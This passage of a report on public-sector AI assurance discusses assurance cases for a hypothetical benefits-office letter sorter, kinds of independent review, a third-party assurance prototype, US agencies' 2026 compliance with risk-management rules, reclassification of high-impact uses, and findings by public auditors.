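The public record should include results as well as descriptions. The DWP's public record of its letter scanner describes the tests done before launch but gives no error rates. A benefits office could publish its scanner's recall, the number of letters used to calculate it and the date of the test. A fraud team might have to withhold details that would help people avoid detection, but an overall error rate would rarely help them do that.

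Record-keeping rules may not preserve what a reviewer needs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a US federal record. An output may become a record if, for example, an agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, it may be an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy once it has created the next record. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow the retention rules.

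The guidance covers only records law, and an agency can keep more than the law requires. If an American letter office treated the sorter's marks as intermediary records and deleted each one after a caseworker handled the letter, it could never determine how many urgent letters the sorter had missed.

### An assurance case for the letter sorter

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define an assurance case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a claim is true. In their framework, the main claim to be shown for any system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks. They say "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk.

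The letter office's main claim could be: "While staff read every letter, the sorter gets help to most people with urgent letters sooner, and the others wait little longer than they would without it." The table lists four supporting claims, with invented evidence for each.

| Supporting claim | Why the argument needs it | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter finds at least 75% of urgent letters | Otherwise too few people benefit | Ten monthly audits put recall between 76% and 86% | The lower figure falls below 75%, or a new rule changes which letters are urgent |
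| Staff read marked letters by the end of the next working day | A mark is useless if the letter still waits | Reading times for the past three months | Marked letters wait longer, or managers cut the team |
| Unmarked letters wait little longer than before | This limits the harm of a miss | An average wait of 10.6 working days, against 10 without the sorter | The average passes 11 days, or staff stop reading unmarked letters |
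| Recall for each named group is within 10 points of recall for everyone else | A good average can hide a group that the sorter fails | The largest gap was 3 points, give or take 5 | The office changes the model or the threshold and has not repeated the test |

Someone who doubts the main claim can now say which part is weak. A disability charity might accept the figure for the average wait but ask whether the audits included handwritten letters. If they did not, the first claim holds only for typed letters, and the office must collect more evidence or narrow the claim.

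CDDO's evidence tracker has columns for a claim, the location of the evidence, its owner and a red, amber or green rating. It has no column for the argument or for what would make the claim false. A team that added those two columns would have a simple assurance case without writing a separate document.

An assurance case covers only the faults its writers thought of. When the text-conversion software stopped reading the backs of letters, the sorter's recall fell to about 64%, so the first claim was false. But the next audit might have been weeks away, and the second claim would have looked stronger because staff had fewer marked letters to read. The office should therefore add a condition that the first claim lapses whenever the daily count of marked letters triggers an alarm.

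### Cases that update from live data

Kapusta and colleagues divide assurance into preparing, establishing and maintaining it. They argue that a system should count as assured only while someone maintains that assurance, which includes revalidating the system at set times or after particular events.

Some safety engineers propose going further and having software update the assurance case from live measurements. Each supporting claim is tied to a measurement and a limit. In the letter office, the software could recalculate the average wait every night. If it passed 11 days, the software would change both the third claim and the main claim from "supported" to "in doubt" and alert the senior responsible owner.

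A figure that is recalculated every day can still reflect mostly old evidence, so it matters which data it uses. Suppose the sorter's recall drops to 62% this month after nine normal months. A typical audit of 400 unmarked letters would now find about 8 urgent ones instead of 4. Averaged over all ten months, recall would still be about 79%, so the first claim would remain "supported". The latest audit alone would give an estimate of 62%, with a range from about 46% to 79%, so it could not show whether recall had fallen below 75%. The software should show both figures, and the office should reread more letters when they differ widely.

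Software also cannot check whether the argument still makes sense. It would not detect that Parliament had changed the rules on missing forms, or that managers planned to stop reading unmarked letters next month. Each piece of evidence should therefore have an expiry date, and a person should reread the whole argument at least once a year.

### Four kinds of review

The people who check the evidence can be close to the system or far from it.

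| Type of review | Who does it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The team that runs the system | Knows the system best | Wants the system to pass |
| Internal independent review | Colleagues outside the team | Can easily get data and interview staff | Answers to the same senior managers |
| Third-party assurance | An outside company, university or other body | Has no part in the service | The organisation under review often chooses and pays it |
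| State audit | A public auditor with powers set by law | Can choose its subjects and publish criticism | Examines few systems, often long after launch |

Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires an internal independent review for high-impact AI in US agencies. CDDO requires independent assurance and an external audit only at R4, so the letter sorter, which is at R3, could run for years without anyone outside the department examining it.

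The label "third-party" can be misleading. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define a third party as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Taken literally, this would include colleagues on other teams in the same organisation. A public body should disclose who chose the reviewers, who paid them and whether they were free to publish their findings.

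Kim and colleagues also distinguish an audit from assurance. In their terms, an audit mainly judges results after deployment and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, takes place throughout its life and helps them improve it. Giving this help can create a conflict of interest, since reviewers may be reluctant to criticise a system they advised on. A department can reduce the risk by changing reviewers every few years.

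### A prototype for third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues released a prototype in January 2026 that outside reviewers could use for many kinds of AI. It has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix** sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should do at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring.
- **An interview guide** contains questions for each of these groups.
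- **A maturity matrix** describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Reviewers grade the process and its outcome separately for each topic.
- **A report template** contains recommendations and one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the reviewers did not get enough access to judge the system.

A supplier that withholds its data should lead to the lowest grade, not a neutral report. South Wales Police would have deserved that grade for bias, because the supplier of its facial recognition software kept the details of its training data secret.

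The researchers tried the prototype on a tool, still in testing, that was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people: one leader, three staff who had designed, developed and deployed the tool, and three users. One user said there was no way to get concrete information about the tool's effect on people who needed housing. The researchers also learned that three successive teams had worked on the tool and that some knowledge had been lost.

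A test of accuracy would have revealed neither of these useful findings. But the researchers interviewed nobody seeking housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. The researchers also did not collect the tool's data, performance figures or documents. The trial therefore tested only the half of the method that examines process. It could not show whether the other half would detect a tool that gave homes to the wrong people.

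In a second trial, on a document-tagging tool that a private company had already abandoned, an employee described "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that outside review may be most valuable at the very start, when a project is still easy to stop. A public body would still need later reviews, because an early one would come before there were any live decisions to check.

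The researchers also interviewed six experts after a ten-minute presentation of the prototype. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a car company and one worked for a non-profit organisation. Most thought the method comprehensive and easy to learn, but one found it too general, and others warned that reviewers might disagree and that mistakes could be serious. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside review, because internal teams know the business better.

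The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, and the experts had not used the prototype, so their praise is weak evidence that it works. A research centre sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC partly funded the study. Kim and colleagues call their findings exploratory and propose following systems over several years, with a comparison group. A government could run such a test by assigning outside reviewers to a randomly chosen half of its new R3 systems and comparing the faults that later appear in each half.

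### The American deadline of April 2026

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices in M-25-21 to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the agencies' published inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What it had done | What remained open |
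|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and withdrew or retired four others | The quality of the work behind the entries |
| NASA | Told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses | No information about appeals for either |
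| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | It did not answer the reporters |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not answer or publish an update. Homeland Security had limited staff during a partial government shutdown, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

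Veterans Affairs appears to have done the most. Its 90 systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, so the checks matter, but a completed field doesn't prove that anyone carried them out. Later that month, in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler pointed out that the department had published less about how it managed risks than the year before. She accepted that the department might still be doing the work but said the missing detail made her less confident.

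Few agencies used waivers to skip a practice. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had already classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the review.

### Reclassification

An agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact no longer has to follow the minimum practices, so it has little need for a waiver. Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. High-impact uses made up 12% of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, compared with about 16% for the comparable categories the year before.

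That fall does not prove that agencies avoided the rules. The total number of uses grew by nearly 70%, so the number in the stricter class probably rose, from about 340 to 430. NASA added about 400 uses by listing research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

Individual cases are more worrying. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* In 2024 the department had listed a tool that would recommend which "notices of concern" about the safety of children released from its care staff should deal with first. The department received hundreds of these notices a day. The 2025 inventory has a very similar tool that extracts information from the notices and checks whether they are complete. The entry does not mention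 prioritizing them, and the department decided that the tool was not high-impact.

If the new tool no longer affects the order of work, the lower class may be right. If it still does, it resembles the letter sorter, except that a missed notice could leave a child in danger. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from the department's brief published explanation.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports OPM's reasoning that the justification for a decision comes from the official who independently reviews the data and logic. This would be true of an ideal reviewer, but in Dratsch's experiment wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. An agency that relies on OPM's reasoning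 should measure whether its officials catch errors, although classifying the AI as not high-impact lets the agency avoid such testing.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. It completed most of the missing entries, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that made oversight harder. The border agency gave no reason for downgrading a tool that checks travellers' identities, and it deleted what it had written about safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency relabelled a number-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration.

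Some entries in the update were better. Homeland Security moved one airport security tool into the high-impact class and described the tool's safeguards. It also explained why it had downgraded a visa database, so outsiders could at least dispute the reasoning.

The department then gave itself a broader exemption. A directive that took effect in September allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that they need no independent review or public notice and never expire. Waivers are sometimes necessary, for example during an emergency, but each should have a public reason and an end date.

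### What public auditors found

Auditors can identify systems missing from an agency's own inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 inspector general's report on a US Small Business Administration pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory. Managers said it was not high-impact, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six of the report's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

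The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined military AI in October 2026. These are not public services of the kind a benefits office runs, but the same management problems can arise. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Defense Department set out 64 lines of work in 2022 to put its principles for responsible AI into practice. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

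| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the department's principles for responsible AI? | 4 said none did |

The ten selected uses cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO does not claim that they do. The answers are officials' statements from the summer of 2025, so the seven who expected monitoring may not all have it. The three who did not know are more informative, because someone responsible for a system should know whether it will be monitored.

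Staff shortages may be part of the explanation. The department's Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortages, but GAO set no completion date.

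Auditors elsewhere have found similar gaps. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it surveyed 70 public bodies and counted 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the public register. In 2025 Australia's National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for AI only partly effective. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found that departments had published just 33 transparency records by January 2025. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms is the most useful model for other auditors, because it examined individual systems as well as policies and lists.

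### Does assurance become paperwork?

Critics fear that agencies will complete forms to satisfy a rule without making anything safer. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned against letting the American deadline become "a box-checking exercise". Kim and colleagues also worry about "performative compliance", in which an organisation uses a review to look responsible.

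The American evidence supports part of this criticism. NASA told reporters that its guardrails were in place while its own inventory listed two as unfinished. Several agencies reduced their duties by changing a label. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* reports that published descriptions are often only a sentence long, which is too short to show whether anyone measured how often a system fails.

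Defenders of record-keeping reply that records let people discover failures, and the same cases support them. Reporters could question NASA's statement because they had its inventory. They noticed that the border agency had deleted its safeguards, because an earlier version survived. In Britain, the DWP's published fairness assessment showed that its advances model worked poorly for older people, and the department decided to retrain it. That example is stronger than the American ones because the record contained measured results and revealed a fault in the service itself. FedScoop mostly found gaps in the records, and those gaps do not show whether any system had harmed anyone.

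Discovery also depends on who reads the records and what they can compare them with. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that agencies write their own inventories, and that some uses have no permanent identifier. If an agency renames a system that has no identifier, outsiders may not notice that it has also lowered the system's class. Federal contracting documents named the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot in January 2026, as Bracken reports, but the inventory the agency published in March left it out, and readers could notice the gap only by comparing the two.

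A record may change nothing even when people read it. Officials had legal advice against Robodebt years before they stopped it. This supports the paperwork objection that a complete file is poor evidence of a safe service, but abandoning the file would make faults harder to find and correct. It would be better to ask for fewer descriptions and more results that someone else can check.

The letter office could test its records in a day by giving a colleague from another department the evidence pack and the stored audit letters. The colleague would try to work out the sorter's current recall and find the name of the person who approved the version in use. If the colleague could not do both without telephoning the team, the office would need to repair its records before the next checkpoint.
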